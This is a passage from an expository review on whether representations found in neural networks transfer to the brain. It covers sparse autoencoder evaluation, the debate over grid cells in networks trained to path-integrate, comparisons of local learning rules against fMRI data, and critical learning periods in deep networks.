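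Hindupur and colleagues then built an autoencoder called SpaDE, whose features respond to how close the activity is to learned points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. On the activity of DINOv2, a vision model, its features were also the best match for each of ten classes of photograph. But SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and they tested it only on concepts that exclude one another. Superposition matters most when several concepts are present at once, so it isn't clear how much of SpaDE's advantage would remain in that case.

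Sparse coding makes the same kind of assumption about vision. Olshausen and Field's program recovered the right components from artificial pictures made of sparse pixels, gratings or edges because those pictures were sums of a few components. Its success on photographs suggests that they, too, are roughly sums of a few components. Researchers have to establish separately that a language model's activity has this structure, and a good reconstruction isn't enough to show it.

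### The method in 2026

Neither set of critics thinks the negative results rule out sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may capture more from a trained model than from a random one, and object only to using average scores as proof. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing current evaluation, not giving "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They also list other problems from 2025, including autoencoders that learn different features from the same data and features that do poorly in practical applications.

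The comparisons with single units described earlier also gave mixed results. Dictionary features had no advantage on verb agreement but a large one on two-word phrases. The result on two-word phrases came from transcoders, which Korznikov and colleagues did not test.

The case that language models have sparse features is therefore stronger than the case that any given autoencoder has found them. Researchers can treat a feature as a hypothesis about what the model represents, and test it by removing the feature and checking that the model's output changes as the feature's description predicts. If current autoencoders mostly recover common features, failing to find a rare concept among an autoencoder's features is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

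## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

A grid cell is a neuron that fires at many regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Each of these places has six nearest neighbours that form a hexagon. Researchers discovered grid cells in 2005 in the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies input to the hippocampus. Place cells, which are in the hippocampus, fire in a less regular pattern. According to *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, a place cell typically fires at only one or two places in a small laboratory enclosure.

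Grid cells come in modules. All the cells in a module have the same spacing and orientation, but their lattices are shifted relative to one another so that together they cover the floor. A rodent has only a few modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

The usual explanation for grid cells is path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* notes that a rat's grid pattern stays sharp over tens of minutes and hundreds of metres of travel. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence from interventions. In the most precise experiment, removing one type of receptor disrupted the grid cells of mice but spared other spatial cells, and the mice got worse at path integration.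 Sorscher, Mel and colleagues are more cautious, because it is hard to disturb grid cells alone (*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, 2023).

A small example shows why a repeating code suits this task. Suppose a corridor has 20 positions. Marking each position with its own place cell would take 20 cells. Two modules need only nine if one has four cells and repeats every four steps and the other has five cells and repeats every five, because each position then activates a different pair. A step forward moves the activity to the next cell in each module, wherever the animal is. Nine cells that fired at scattered places could also identify the positions, but the effect of a step would differ from place to place, and the brain would have to learn each effect separately.

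This suggests that grid cells arise from the structure of the task, so any system that has to path-integrate will develop them. If this hypothesis is right, they should appear in an artificial network trained to path-integrate, even if nobody designed it to have them.

### The 2018 networks

Two groups reported in 2018 that they do. Both used recurrent networks, which update their activity g at each step from their previous activity and the animal's velocity v:

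g(t + 1) = f(W g(t) + M v(t) + b).

W and M are weights, b is a list of offsets and f is the nonlinearity. The training program compares the network's output with an encoding of the animal's true position. The researchers choose the encoding, and their choice turned out to matter a great deal.

In *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network of 100 tanh units, whose activity can be negative, to output the x and y coordinates of a simulated animal. They judged by eye which units looked like grid cells. Some units had several firing fields in a regular arrangement, and others responded to walls or to parallel bands across the arena. The units that responded to walls appeared first during training, just as border cells appear first in young rats.

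The shape of the networks' grids depended on the shape of the arena. The grids were rectangular in square arenas and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas rats have hexagonal grids even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei noted that laboratory rats have usually experienced enclosures of other shapes, and suggested testing whether a rat raised in a single square environment would develop square grids. Their networks also had only one scale of grid.

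Grid-like units appeared only when Cueva and Wei added noise to the units, set the speed to zero for much of the time, and penalised squared activity. So even the first positive result depended on more than the task. Cueva and Wei acknowledged this and regarded the penalty as a stand-in for the metabolic energy that neurons use. On that reading, grid cells come from path integration together with a biological constraint.

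In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino and colleagues (2018) used an LSTM, a more complex recurrent network whose units have gates that control what they remember. They trained its output to match simulated place cells, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) firing field. Grid-like units appeared in an extra layer between the LSTM and the output. Banino and colleagues counted a unit as grid-like if its grid score was significantly high. The score is high if a map of the unit's average activity at each place matches itself after a 60-degree turn but not after a 30-degree turn. Across 100 retrainings, an average of 23% of units were grid-like. None were grid-like without regularisation such as dropout.

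Sorscher and colleagues later compared Banino's units with smoothed random noise. Smoothing turns noise into fairly evenly spaced blobs, and some of the resulting maps get high grid scores by chance. Banino's units scored no higher than the noise. The network also failed outside its training arena. When the simulated animal walked past where a wall had been, the units usually kept the values they had at the wall.

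### A recipe for hexagons

Sorscher and colleagues obtained much clearer hexagons from a simple recurrent network by using non-negative (ReLU) units and giving the target place cells a centre-surround shape, with a positive bump surrounded by a ring of negative values. A weight penalty also helped the network keep track of position beyond the walls.

In all three architectures that Sorscher and colleagues tested, broad targets with no surround gave square grids, centre-surround targets alone gave irregular patterns, and centre-surround targets combined with non-negativity gave hexagonal grids. One of the three was a feedforward network that received place-cell activity as input and did no path integration. Dordek and colleagues had already found hexagonal grids in that kind of network in 2016, and Sorscher and colleagues accept that it is a counterexample to inferring path integration from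 grid cells.

Their theory explains why the architecture made so little difference. Let P be a table of the target activities at every place, and let g be one unit's activity at those places. The theory looks for the g that minimises

‖P − g gᵀP‖² + cost(g), with gᵀg = 1.

The first term is the error in reconstructing the targets from that one unit, and the second penalises negative activity. Neither term includes velocity. If the similarity between the targets at two places depends only on the distance and direction between them, the first term is smallest when the unit's activity forms a wave across the floor that matches the strongest wave in the targets. For centre-surround targets, the strongest waves all have the same wavelength but can run in any direction, so many combinations of them reconstruct the targets equally well.

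Sorscher and colleagues prove that non-negativity breaks the tie in favour of three waves at 60 degrees to each other, which add up to a hexagonal grid. Some intuition comes from how far each pattern dips below its average, because a unit that can't go negative needs a baseline large enough to offset that dip. A single wave dips 1.41 standard deviations, two waves at right angles (a square grid) dip 2, and three waves at 60 degrees with their crests aligned dip only 1.22, so the hexagonal pattern needs the smallest baseline. The same pressure favours single-variable neurons in the energy theory.

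### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete asked how often networks trained to path-integrate develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They used four architectures and four nonlinearities, and also varied the optimiser, dropout, weight penalty, starting weights and, most importantly, the target output.

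A network passed the navigation test if its average error was below 10 cm. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one of its units had a grid score above 0.8. This grid-score criterion is very lenient, because a unit can reach that score with a roughly triangular pattern that never repeats. The team also focused on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have made grids more common.

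Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but fewer than 10% of these had even one possible grid unit, as Schaeffer and colleagues report in a summary of the work. The target made most of the difference:

| Target for the output | Result |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | No grid cells |
| Distance and angle | No grid cells |
| Gaussian place cells | No grid cells |
| Difference of Gaussians | Almost never |
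| Difference of softmaxes, well-chosen width | Grid cells, in one module |

The last two targets both have a centre and a surround. A difference of Gaussians subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one. A difference of softmaxes does the same after scaling each bump so that its values over all the output units add up to one. Earlier papers by Sorscher's group described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published code used softmaxes. When they trained networks on the version described in the papers, no grids appeared.

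The theory itself explains why. In one dimension, the strength of a wave of frequency k in a difference of Gaussians is

αₑσₑ exp(−σₑ²k²/2) − αᵢσᵢ exp(−σᵢ²k²/2),

where αₑ and σₑ are the height and width of the centre, and αᵢ and σᵢ are those of the surround. Suppose the heights are both 1 and the widths are 1 and 2. At k = 0, which means a uniform level with no pattern, the result is −1. The highest positive value at any other frequency is only about 0.38, so the uniform level dominates. Doubling the height of the centre brings the uniform level to zero and leaves a clear peak of about 0.94. Softmax scaling achieves this balance automatically.

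In two dimensions, a surround twice as wide as the centre balances it only if the centre is four times as high as the surround. When Schaeffer and colleagues searched the range where the theory allows grids, only one of 1,086 runs did as well as runs with softmax targets, and its centre was about 3.57 times as high as its surround. Two more runs with the same settings but different starting weights failed, so the right balance made grids possible but did not reliably produce them.

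The team then made the targets that had produced grids more like real place cells, which often have several firing fields of different sizes. The networks still tracked position accurately, but the grids disappeared. Even the networks that did produce grids lacked the brain's range of grid scales. Each had a single module, and its spacing depended on the width the researchers had chosen for the targets, so the spacing was not a prediction about the brain.

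The 10% figure depends on how many runs the team gave to each setting, so it isn't the probability that path integration produces grid cells. A sweep with more softmax targets would have had a higher rate. The stronger evidence is that changing the target removed the grids but left navigation intact. The case against Cueva and Wei is also incomplete. Schaeffer and colleagues list dropout and a weight penalty among their choices, but not the activity penalty or the long pauses in movement that Cueva and Wei used. The failure of x and y targets therefore doesn't rule out grids under Cueva and Wei's full set of conditions.

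### The reply

Sorscher and colleagues answered the criticism in a 2022 note, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) describe and dispute its argument in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. Sorscher and colleagues took the criticism to be about undisclosed fine-tuning, and replied that the theory had already predicted when grids would fail to appear. They also reported that the softmax recipe was robust to the width of the targets, and included new code in which Gaussian targets produced grids.

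The reply is right that the theory specifies conditions. The 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues describes both non-negative firing and centre-surround outputs as essential. But its first highlight mentions only path integration and non-negative firing, leaving out centre-surround outputs, the condition that mattered most in the sweep.

The two sides tested robustness over different ranges. The reply varied the width from 11 to 13 cm and found grids throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues had varied it from 8 to 20 cm and reported that 12 cm worked well but 11 and 13 cm did not. Their networks had 1,024 units and the reply's had 4,096, so they repeated the wider sweep with 4,096 units and again found that grids were highly sensitive to the width. The results at 11 and 13 cm still conflict, but the widths that worked for either side fall in a narrow range.

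The new code for Gaussian targets used an architecture like Banino's, with 50% dropout, and produced square grids. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the grids vanished if they lowered the dropout or the learning rate, or switched to another optimiser. The network integrated paths well with or without these changes. They also trained the simple recurrent network on Gaussian targets with widths from 5 to 50 cm, and its units looked no more grid-like than smoothed noise.

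They also raised a problem for the theory, which predicts that non-negativity favours hexagons over squares. Replacing tanh with ReLU in their softmax networks increased the hexagonal scores, but it increased the square scores more, and the same networks contained both kinds of grid.

Much of the remaining dispute is about whether the targets are plausible. Recorded place cells don't have an inhibitory surround. Sorscher and colleagues can answer that the target stands for the input to place cells, where inhibition need not show up as negative firing, and that any spatial signals with the same correlations would work. Dorrell and Whittington accept that such a link could be an interesting prediction but know of no evidence for it. They find the fine-tuning complaint less serious, because the brain could use the right settings. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions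 Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, conclude that real grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

A good match to brain recordings doesn't settle the question. In an earlier study by Nayebi and colleagues, networks with softmax targets predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. But Sorscher and colleagues found that random patterns with the same averages and correlations as the recordings predicted rat neurons about as well as another rat's neurons did. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that networks score well on such tests partly because their activity varies along many dimensions, which makes a close linear fit easier.

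### Do the grid units track position?

If path integration explains the grids, removing the grid units should impair path integration. Sorscher and colleagues removed the units with the highest grid scores from their network, and its position estimates became much worse. Removing the units with the lowest scores had little effect.

Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, extended the same model to three environments but found that removing the most grid-like units did no more harm than removing units at random. The crucial units were a group of 604 out of 4,096, most of which responded to bands across the arena. After the team removed 200 of this group, the network lost almost all ability to track position. Only 56 of these 604 units were also among the 604 most grid-like, fewer than the roughly 89 expected by chance.

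The two experiments used different comparisons, which may explain part of the conflict. Removing grid units can do more harm than removing the least grid-like units, but no more than removing random ones. The experiments also used different numbers of environments. With either result, a high grid score alone doesn't establish that a unit performs path integration.

Dorrell and Whittington describe a later analysis by Chu and colleagues that explains the band-like units. The network splits two-dimensional movement into two one-dimensional problems and tracks each with its own group of units. It then builds hexagonal grids from the bands because the target rewards grids. This would make the grids in these networks more a way of producing the required output than the mechanism that tracks position.

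### What each ingredient contributes

Dorrell and Whittington still think path integration explains grid cells, but only in combination with a precise code for position and biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates. They reach this view by treating different features of grid cells separately.

Hexagons need non-negative activity and something that favours waves of a particular length. One way to favour a length is to use centre-surround targets. Another is to require that distances between activity patterns match physical distances, but only for places near each other. Very long waves change too little over such short distances to represent them, while very short waves make nearby places look too different. *Hexagons all the way down* reports that objectives of this kind have given cleaner grids than the early networks, with every unit grid-like in one case. These objectives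 can produce hexagons without path integration.

Path integration aligns the axes. Without it, the hexagonal units fall into two groups whose lattices are rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other, which is not what researchers see in animals. With it, the units form a proper module of shifted copies. The mathematical version of the requirement is

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x) for every position x.

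The same weights W(Δx) must therefore produce the right change for a given step, such as a step forward in the corridor, wherever the animal is. A code that only had to identify positions would do better without this regularity, because all the cells in a module fail to distinguish the same sets of places. Several kinds of recurrent network develop an aligned module when they have both path integration and a suitable objective, and so has one trained with predictive coding, a more local learning method.

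Whether a network develops several modules depends on how its objective measures precision. A linear measure keeps rewarding the network for separating places whose codes are already far apart, whereas a nonlinear measure stops. One version scores the confusion between two places as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between their codes. Increasing d from 0 to 1 reduces confusion from 1 to 0.61, but increasing it from 3 to 4 reduces confusion only from 0.011 to 0.0003. The network therefore gains most from separating places it still confuses, and combining modules is an efficient way to do this.

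Dorrell and Whittington computed the best non-negative code in each case when there are fewer neurons than positions:

| | Linear measure | Nonlinear measure |
|---|---|---|
| No path integration | Place cells | Place cells with several scattered fields |
| Path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

When there were more neurons than positions, simple place cells were the best code in all four cases. A limited number of neurons is therefore also part of the explanation for grid cells. This matters for transfer because an artificial network can have far more units than its task needs.

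Schaeffer and others have also trained networks that develop several aligned modules without any place-cell targets. They combined path integration with non-negative activity of fixed total strength, a penalty on activity, the matching of nearby distances, and a nonlinear penalty on confusing different places. Dorrell and Whittington take this result as strong support for their account. The list is long, though, and they acknowledge that researchers still don't know exactly which constraints are necessary.

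Trained networks also lack a mechanism that seems to exist in the brain. Some entorhinal neurons, called conjunctive cells, fire in a grid pattern but only when the animal faces a particular direction. In hand-built models, each ordinary grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same grid. These then excite grid cells whose grids are shifted in the direction of movement, which shifts the network's activity as the animal moves. Connections estimated from recordings in animals match this arrangement. No trained network has been reported to use it. Standard recurrent networks use band-like units instead, and the networks with several modules have a separate set of weights for each movement, which makes conjunctive cells unnecessary.

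### Testing whether the task is the cause

Banino and colleagues retrained their network 100 times and found a similar share of grid-like units each time. The result therefore didn't depend on a lucky run, but repeating the same setup can't show which design choices matter. To support an explanation based on the task, researchers would have to show that grid cells still appear when they change design choices that aren't part of that explanation.

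Changing the output from place cells to x and y coordinates is a reasonable test of the claim that path integration is enough to produce grid cells, because the network still has to track its position. Lowering the dropout is also a reasonable test, as long as the network still navigates well. Removing non-negativity is not a fair test of a hypothesis that includes it. A sweep may therefore refute a broad claim without refuting a narrower one, as happened here. Path integration alone doesn't produce grid cells, but it may well explain why the cells in a module are aligned.

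Such tests are possible because small networks take little compute to train. Retraining a large language model thousands of times would take far too much, so researchers would need to test a similar claim about a large model in smaller ones first.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect hypotheses about what a whole population represents to transfer more often than hypotheses about the tuning of single neurons. Their sweep fits this expectation. Networks that path-integrated necessarily had information about position in their activity, but the firing patterns of their single units depended on the details of training. Contravariance theory would also allow for this result if the task was easy enough to have many solutions. A researcher who trains a network to navigate can reasonably expect it to represent position, but not to develop hexagonal firing patterns unless the training setup favours them.

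## Local learning rules and the representations they produce

Most of the networks in the grid-cell dispute learned by backpropagation, which a brain probably can't carry out exactly. If the brain's own learning rule shapes its representations, findings about those representations may not transfer to networks that learn differently. Researchers can test whether the learning rule affects representations by training the same network on the same data with different rules and comparing the results.

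### What backpropagation requires

Backpropagation gives every unit an error signal δ, which measures how a change in that unit's input would affect the loss. It calculates the signals for one layer from those of the layer above:

δ_l = f′(z_l) × (W_{l+1}ᵀ δ_{l+1}).

Here z_l lists the layer's input sums, f′ is the slope of the nonlinearity, and Wᵀ is the table of forward weights used in reverse. Each weight then changes in proportion to δ at its receiving unit times the activity of its sending unit.

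That last step is local, but delivering the right δ to each unit is difficult. Lv, Gu and colleagues (2024) review the main objections in *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing*. The backward path needs an exact copy of the forward weights, and real neurons are unlikely to share such precise information. The network also has to alternate between forward and backward phases, and its errors can be negative, unlike firing rates.

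### Three alternatives

Feedback alignment avoids copying weights by replacing Wᵀ with a fixed random matrix, B. Suppose two hidden units feed one output with weights 0.5 and −0.2, and the output is too high by 1. Backpropagation sends back 0.5 and −0.2. Feedback alignment might send back 0.3 and 0.1, which pushes the second unit the wrong way. But if both hidden activities drop by a small multiple of these signals, the output falls by 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.13 times that multiple, so the error still shrinks. The method works as long as this sum is positive on average. Training tends to make it positive because the forward weights come to align roughly with B.

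In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and separate error units measure how far off the prediction is. Take a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, with both weights equal to 1. The input is 1 and the target output is 2. At first the hidden activity is 1, so its own error is 0 and the output error is 1. The network holds the input and target fixed and adjusts the hidden activity h to minimise the total squared error,

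(h − 1)² + (2 − h)².

The minimum is at h = 1.5, where both errors are 0.5. Each weight then changes in proportion to its sending unit's activity times the error at its receiving unit. This product is 0.5 for the first weight and 0.75 for the second, so both weights grow. The output error affects the change in the first weight without a separate backward pass. However, the standard version still uses the forward weights in reverse while the activities settle, and it has two phases.

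Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, comes from experiments on real synapses. A connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after:

Δw = A exp(−Δt/τ) if the sender fires first, and −A exp(−Δt/τ) if the receiver does.

In the STDP formula, Δt is the gap between the two spikes. With A = 0.003 and τ = 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds changes the weight by 0.0018 and a gap of 40 milliseconds by only 0.0004. The formula does not depend on whether the network's answer was right, so STDP picks up regularities in the input but needs something else to connect them to a task. The formula is also an idealisation. Lv and colleagues point out that the effect in living tissue varies with the type of neuron, the synapse's position on the dendrite and the presence of neuromodulators.

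### Four rules against human brain scans

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, April 2026) compared backpropagation and these three alternatives with an untrained baseline. All five conditions used the same small network of three convolutional and two fully connected layers. Training used 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, each 32 pixels square, and Leutenegger repeated it from five sets of starting weights.

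The brain data came from THINGS, a collection of functional MRI scans, which measure blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Three people each looked at 720 photographs of objects. The networks received the same photographs at 224 pixels. Representational similarity analysis compared the networks' first layer with V1 and their third layer with the lateral occipital complex (LOC), an area that responds to objects.

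| Condition | Test accuracy | Similarity to V1 | Similarity to LOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 |

In V1, the untrained network beat backpropagation by 0.031 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.043). Trained networks did better than the untrained one only in LOC, where backpropagation led by 0.011 (0.002 to 0.021), predictive coding and STDP were also ahead, and feedback alignment was borderline. If these results were sound, they would suggest that V1-like representations come mostly from the architecture, and that learning matters only in later areas.

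The effects are tiny, though. A rank correlation of 0.053 accounts for less than 0.3% of the variation in the ranks. The scans are part of the reason, since one person's V1 data correlated at only 0.051 with the average of the other two. Each photograph's average brightness alone matched V1 as well as the best network did.

The study also can't show whether edge detectors, the best-known feature of V1, depend on the learning rule, because none of the rules produced clear ones. The networks' first-layer filters were patches of opposing colours, and training did not make them noticeably more like edges.

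### How training changed the match to V1

*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), a May follow-up by the same author, measured similarity at eight points during training. It originally reported that backpropagation removed 90% of the match to V1 in one pass through the data, while predictive coding and STDP preserved much more. This looked like good evidence that local rules keep representations brain-like.

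The difference came from a software fault. The networks contained batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using averages stored during training. In the predictive-coding and STDP networks, the program kept recalculating those averages from the test photographs, which removed the drift the study was trying to measure. With the fault fixed, V1 similarity fell over 40 passes by 0.040 for predictive coding, 0.031 for backpropagation and 0.018 for STDP, so predictive coding now did worse than backpropagation.

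Even the repaired figure is weak evidence about predictive coding as a learning rule. Training moved the predictive-coding network's first-layer weights by only 2% of their initial size, compared with 29% under backpropagation, and didn't change its third-layer weights at all. Leutenegger suspects that the stored averages caused the loss of similarity, but hasn't tested this. The network's small lead at LOC can't come from learning in the third layer's filters, so it is also weak evidence about the rule.

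The conditions differed in more than the learning rule. The feedback alignment and STDP networks started with weights about 2.4 times as large as those in the other networks. In the predictive-coding and STDP networks, backpropagation still trained the fully connected layers. The networks also reached very different accuracies, so a gap between two rules may only mean that one network had learned less.

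### The untrained advantage at V1

Two later papers by the same author undercut the April result. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, August 2026) tested the same kind of network at six image sizes. At 32 pixels, the size used in training, the untrained network had no advantage over one trained with backpropagation (a difference of −0.001). The gap grew steadily as the photographs got larger.

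In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (November 2026), Leutenegger traced the untrained network's advantage to how the analysis normalised the scans. Some voxels respond more than others to almost everything, so the patterns for all images share a common profile. Two photographs that both drive V1 strongly will then have highly correlated patterns, even if they have nothing else in common. The comparison therefore mostly measures how strongly each image drives V1, which depends on the image's contrast. The untrained network's similarities between images reflected response strength more than the trained network's did, which raised its score, although it was no better at matching the strength of V1's response to each image.

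The original analysis averaged over all of a person's scanning sessions to remove the common profile. But each person had seen all 720 photographs in one session, which had its own profile. Subtracting that session's profile cut the advantage from 0.030 to 0.005.

Leutenegger then predicted that the untrained network's advantage would appear in a second dataset, with eight people, if the scans were left unnormalised, and it appeared in all eight. With that dataset's usual normalisation, none of 28 different analyses favoured the untrained network. Another method, which fits a linear map from the network's units to each voxel, put backpropagation ahead in both datasets, and ahead of all three local rules in THINGS. One analysis using a different distance measure still favours the untrained network in THINGS, for unknown reasons, but not in the second dataset.

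We no longer have good reason to think that training makes early layers less like V1. We also can't conclude much about learning rules from the reversed ranking. Simple maps of brightness and local contrast predicted V1 better than any of the small networks did, so the ranking compares learning rules using networks that are all poor models of V1.

The result at LOC has held up better. In THINGS, backpropagation beat the untrained network in all 36 versions of the analysis, although the interval excluded zero in only 20. It was also ahead in all eight people in the second dataset, in a region chosen to resemble LOC. Training therefore seems to matter there, but whether the choice of rule matters is unresolved. The difference between backpropagation and feedback alignment at LOC was 0.004, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.010, so the true difference could be nearly as large as backpropagation's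 lead over the untrained network.

Lv and colleagues also compared networks trained by different rules with brain scans. The cosine similarity scores were nearly identical, between 0.793 and 0.813. This is weak evidence that the rule hardly matters, because cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers. Two unrelated lists drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 have an expected score of about 0.75. Without an untrained baseline, it isn't clear how much of the similarity comes from training.

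### Grid cells under a different rule

Grid cells make a clearer test because the pattern is easy to see and researchers already know several conditions that produce or remove it. Tang, Barron and Bogacz (2024), in *Learning Grid Cells by Predictive Coding*, trained a recurrent network to track its position in a simulated arena. It had the same structure as the networks that others had trained with backpropagation through time, which sends errors back through every earlier step as well as every layer. At each step t, the predictive-coding network instead minimises

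‖p(t) − f(W_out g(t))‖² + ‖g(t) − h(W ĝ(t − 1) + M v(t))‖²,

where p is the place-cell target, g the network's activity, v the velocity, and f and h nonlinear functions. The first term is the error in predicting the place cells. The second is the error in predicting the network's present activity from ĝ(t − 1), the activity it settled on one step earlier. After g settles, each weight changes according to the error and activity at its two ends.

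The predictive-coding network tracked position nearly as well as one trained with backpropagation through time, and it developed hexagonal units with similar grid scores. When the simulated animal moved faster, the predictive-coding network had the more regular grids.

Changing other parts of the setup had much larger effects. With Gaussian place cells as targets, the network still tracked position but the hexagons disappeared. They also disappeared when the hidden units could go negative. Both changes have the same effects on networks trained by backpropagation, so the hexagonal pattern seems to depend more on the targets and non-negativity than on the learning rule. When Tang and colleagues removed the velocity input, the network estimated position less accurately than a guess that the animal never moved, yet the grids remained. This adds to the evidence that grid units don't require successful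 path integration.

However, Tang and colleagues show mathematically that their rule approximates backpropagation cut off after one time step. The main difference is that the settled activity ĝ includes a correction for the previous step's error, which carries forward some information about earlier errors. A network trained with the cut-off version of backpropagation also developed hexagons, though weaker ones. This shows that grids can form without long-range error signals, but not that they would form under a rule with no error signal, such as plain STDP. Earlier models learned grids with spike-timing and other local rules, but Tang and colleagues consider those rules too specialised to explain learning elsewhere in the brain.

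The best version of their network also uses softmax as its output function. Softmax links all the output units, and it's unclear how a real circuit could compute the correction it requires. Replacing softmax with tanh, which acts on each unit separately, lowered the grid scores, but hexagons were still visible.

### What is represented and how learning proceeds

A claim about representation is about what learning produces, and different learning rules can produce the same representation. Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026) give a small example in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*. They built rules from simple products of the weights and activities in a layer and its neighbours, and searched by computer for combinations that reduce a network's overall loss. The rules they found don't use backpropagation, although the search did.

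One three-layer network learned to reproduce single rows of pixels from handwritten digits. Its average loss was 1.90 with the discovered rule, compared with 1.27 for backpropagation and 3.35 when backpropagation trained only the last two layers. The loss fell more slowly with the discovered rule than with backpropagation, but the final weights had a similar structure. Perin and colleagues judged this similarity from pictures of the weights, and the networks are far smaller than those in practical use.

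The learning rule could still affect the representation when a task has several good solutions. In the XOR variant described earlier, the network may have settled on the solution it learned faster. If so, a rule that changed which solution is learned faster could change the result. If contravariance theory is right, harder tasks have fewer good solutions, so the choice of rule should matter less, provided that the rule can solve them at all.

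That condition is a serious one. Lv and colleagues trained convolutional networks with each rule on three image collections, and the alternatives fell further behind as the tasks got harder:

| Rule | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 99.6% | 73.6% | 52.5% |
| Feedback alignment | 97.0% | 59.6% | 33.3% |
| Predictive coding | 99.1% | 56.1% | 16.3% |
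| STDP | 91.7% | 33.2% | Did not converge |

Credit assignment, or working out how much each weight contributed to an error, probably explains much of this. Hypotheses about credit assignment depend directly on the learning rule, because the rules differ in how they deliver that information. STDP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was much higher, at 57%, in Leutenegger's study, which used backpropagation to train the final layers on top of the STDP features. A hypothesis about how quickly brains learn is also unlikely to transfer to a network that receives much more precise error signals.

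Interference, where learning one thing damages another, should also depend on the learning rule, because it happens when learning changes weights that an earlier skill still needs. Two networks with different rules could form nearly the same representation of a first task, then lose it at different rates while learning a second. So a hypothesis about how brains avoid forgetting, or why they lose plasticity with age, needs to be tested under the network's own learning rule, even if the network's representations closely match the brain's.

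## Critical periods in learning

Brains become less plastic (less able to change) as they age. A critical period is a stretch of early life in which experience has effects that later experience can't undo. In the 1960s Wiesel and Hubel covered one eye of young kittens, and the kittens permanently lost vision in that eye. Cataracts in infancy can do similar harm in people, and how well the eye recovers after surgery depends on when the cataract appeared and how long it lasted. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, say that uncorrected early eye defects leave about one adult in fifty with amblyopia, or reduced acuity in one eye.

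People also seem to have a critical period for language. Those who start a second language after childhood usually end up with a stronger accent and a weaker command of the grammar than those who start early. Adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language, but Korean children adopted by French families later showed no recognition of Korean, even though some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

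### Maturation or experience

One explanation for critical periods is that a biological programme lowers plasticity at a set age, for example by pruning unused synapses, mostly in late childhood and adolescence. The other is that learning itself stabilises the connections, which psychologists call entrenchment. An early version of this idea relied on units with an S-shaped response between 0 and 1. Backpropagation multiplies a unit's error signal by the slope of its response, which for these units is a(1 − a), where a is the activity. The slope is 0.25 at an activity of 0.5, where untrained units tend to be, but only 0.02 at 0.98, so the same error changes a trained unit's weights much less. ReLU units don't flatten out when they are active, so entrenchment in modern networks would need another cause.

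An ordinary network has no maturational programme, so only the second explanation predicts that it will have critical periods. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, distinguish two strong claims, each of which a single counterexample could refute: that critical periods require innate constraints, and that successful learning always produces them.

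The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, complicates such tests. Most training recipes lower it over time, so a network trained this way loses plasticity on a schedule.

### Blurred photographs

Achille and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs. To imitate a cataract, they blurred every picture by shrinking it from 32 pixels square to 8 and enlarging it again. They switched to clear pictures after different numbers of epochs (passes through the data), then trained every network for another 160 epochs.

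If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained only on clear pictures, and its final error was up to three times as high. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but started at different times. It did the most harm when it started at around epoch 30, while accuracy would normally be rising fast, and little or none when it started after accuracy had levelled off. Kittens with one eye covered for 10 to 12 days at different ages show a similarly shaped curve. The match is loose, because the team rescaled the curves to compare them, and the kittens still had one uncovered eye while the network had no clear input.

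Other deficits had different effects:

| Early training on | Lasting effect |
|---|---|
| Blurred pictures | Large loss of accuracy |
| Random noise in place of pictures | Smaller loss |
| Upside-down pictures | Almost none |
| Pictures with the labels swapped around | Almost none |

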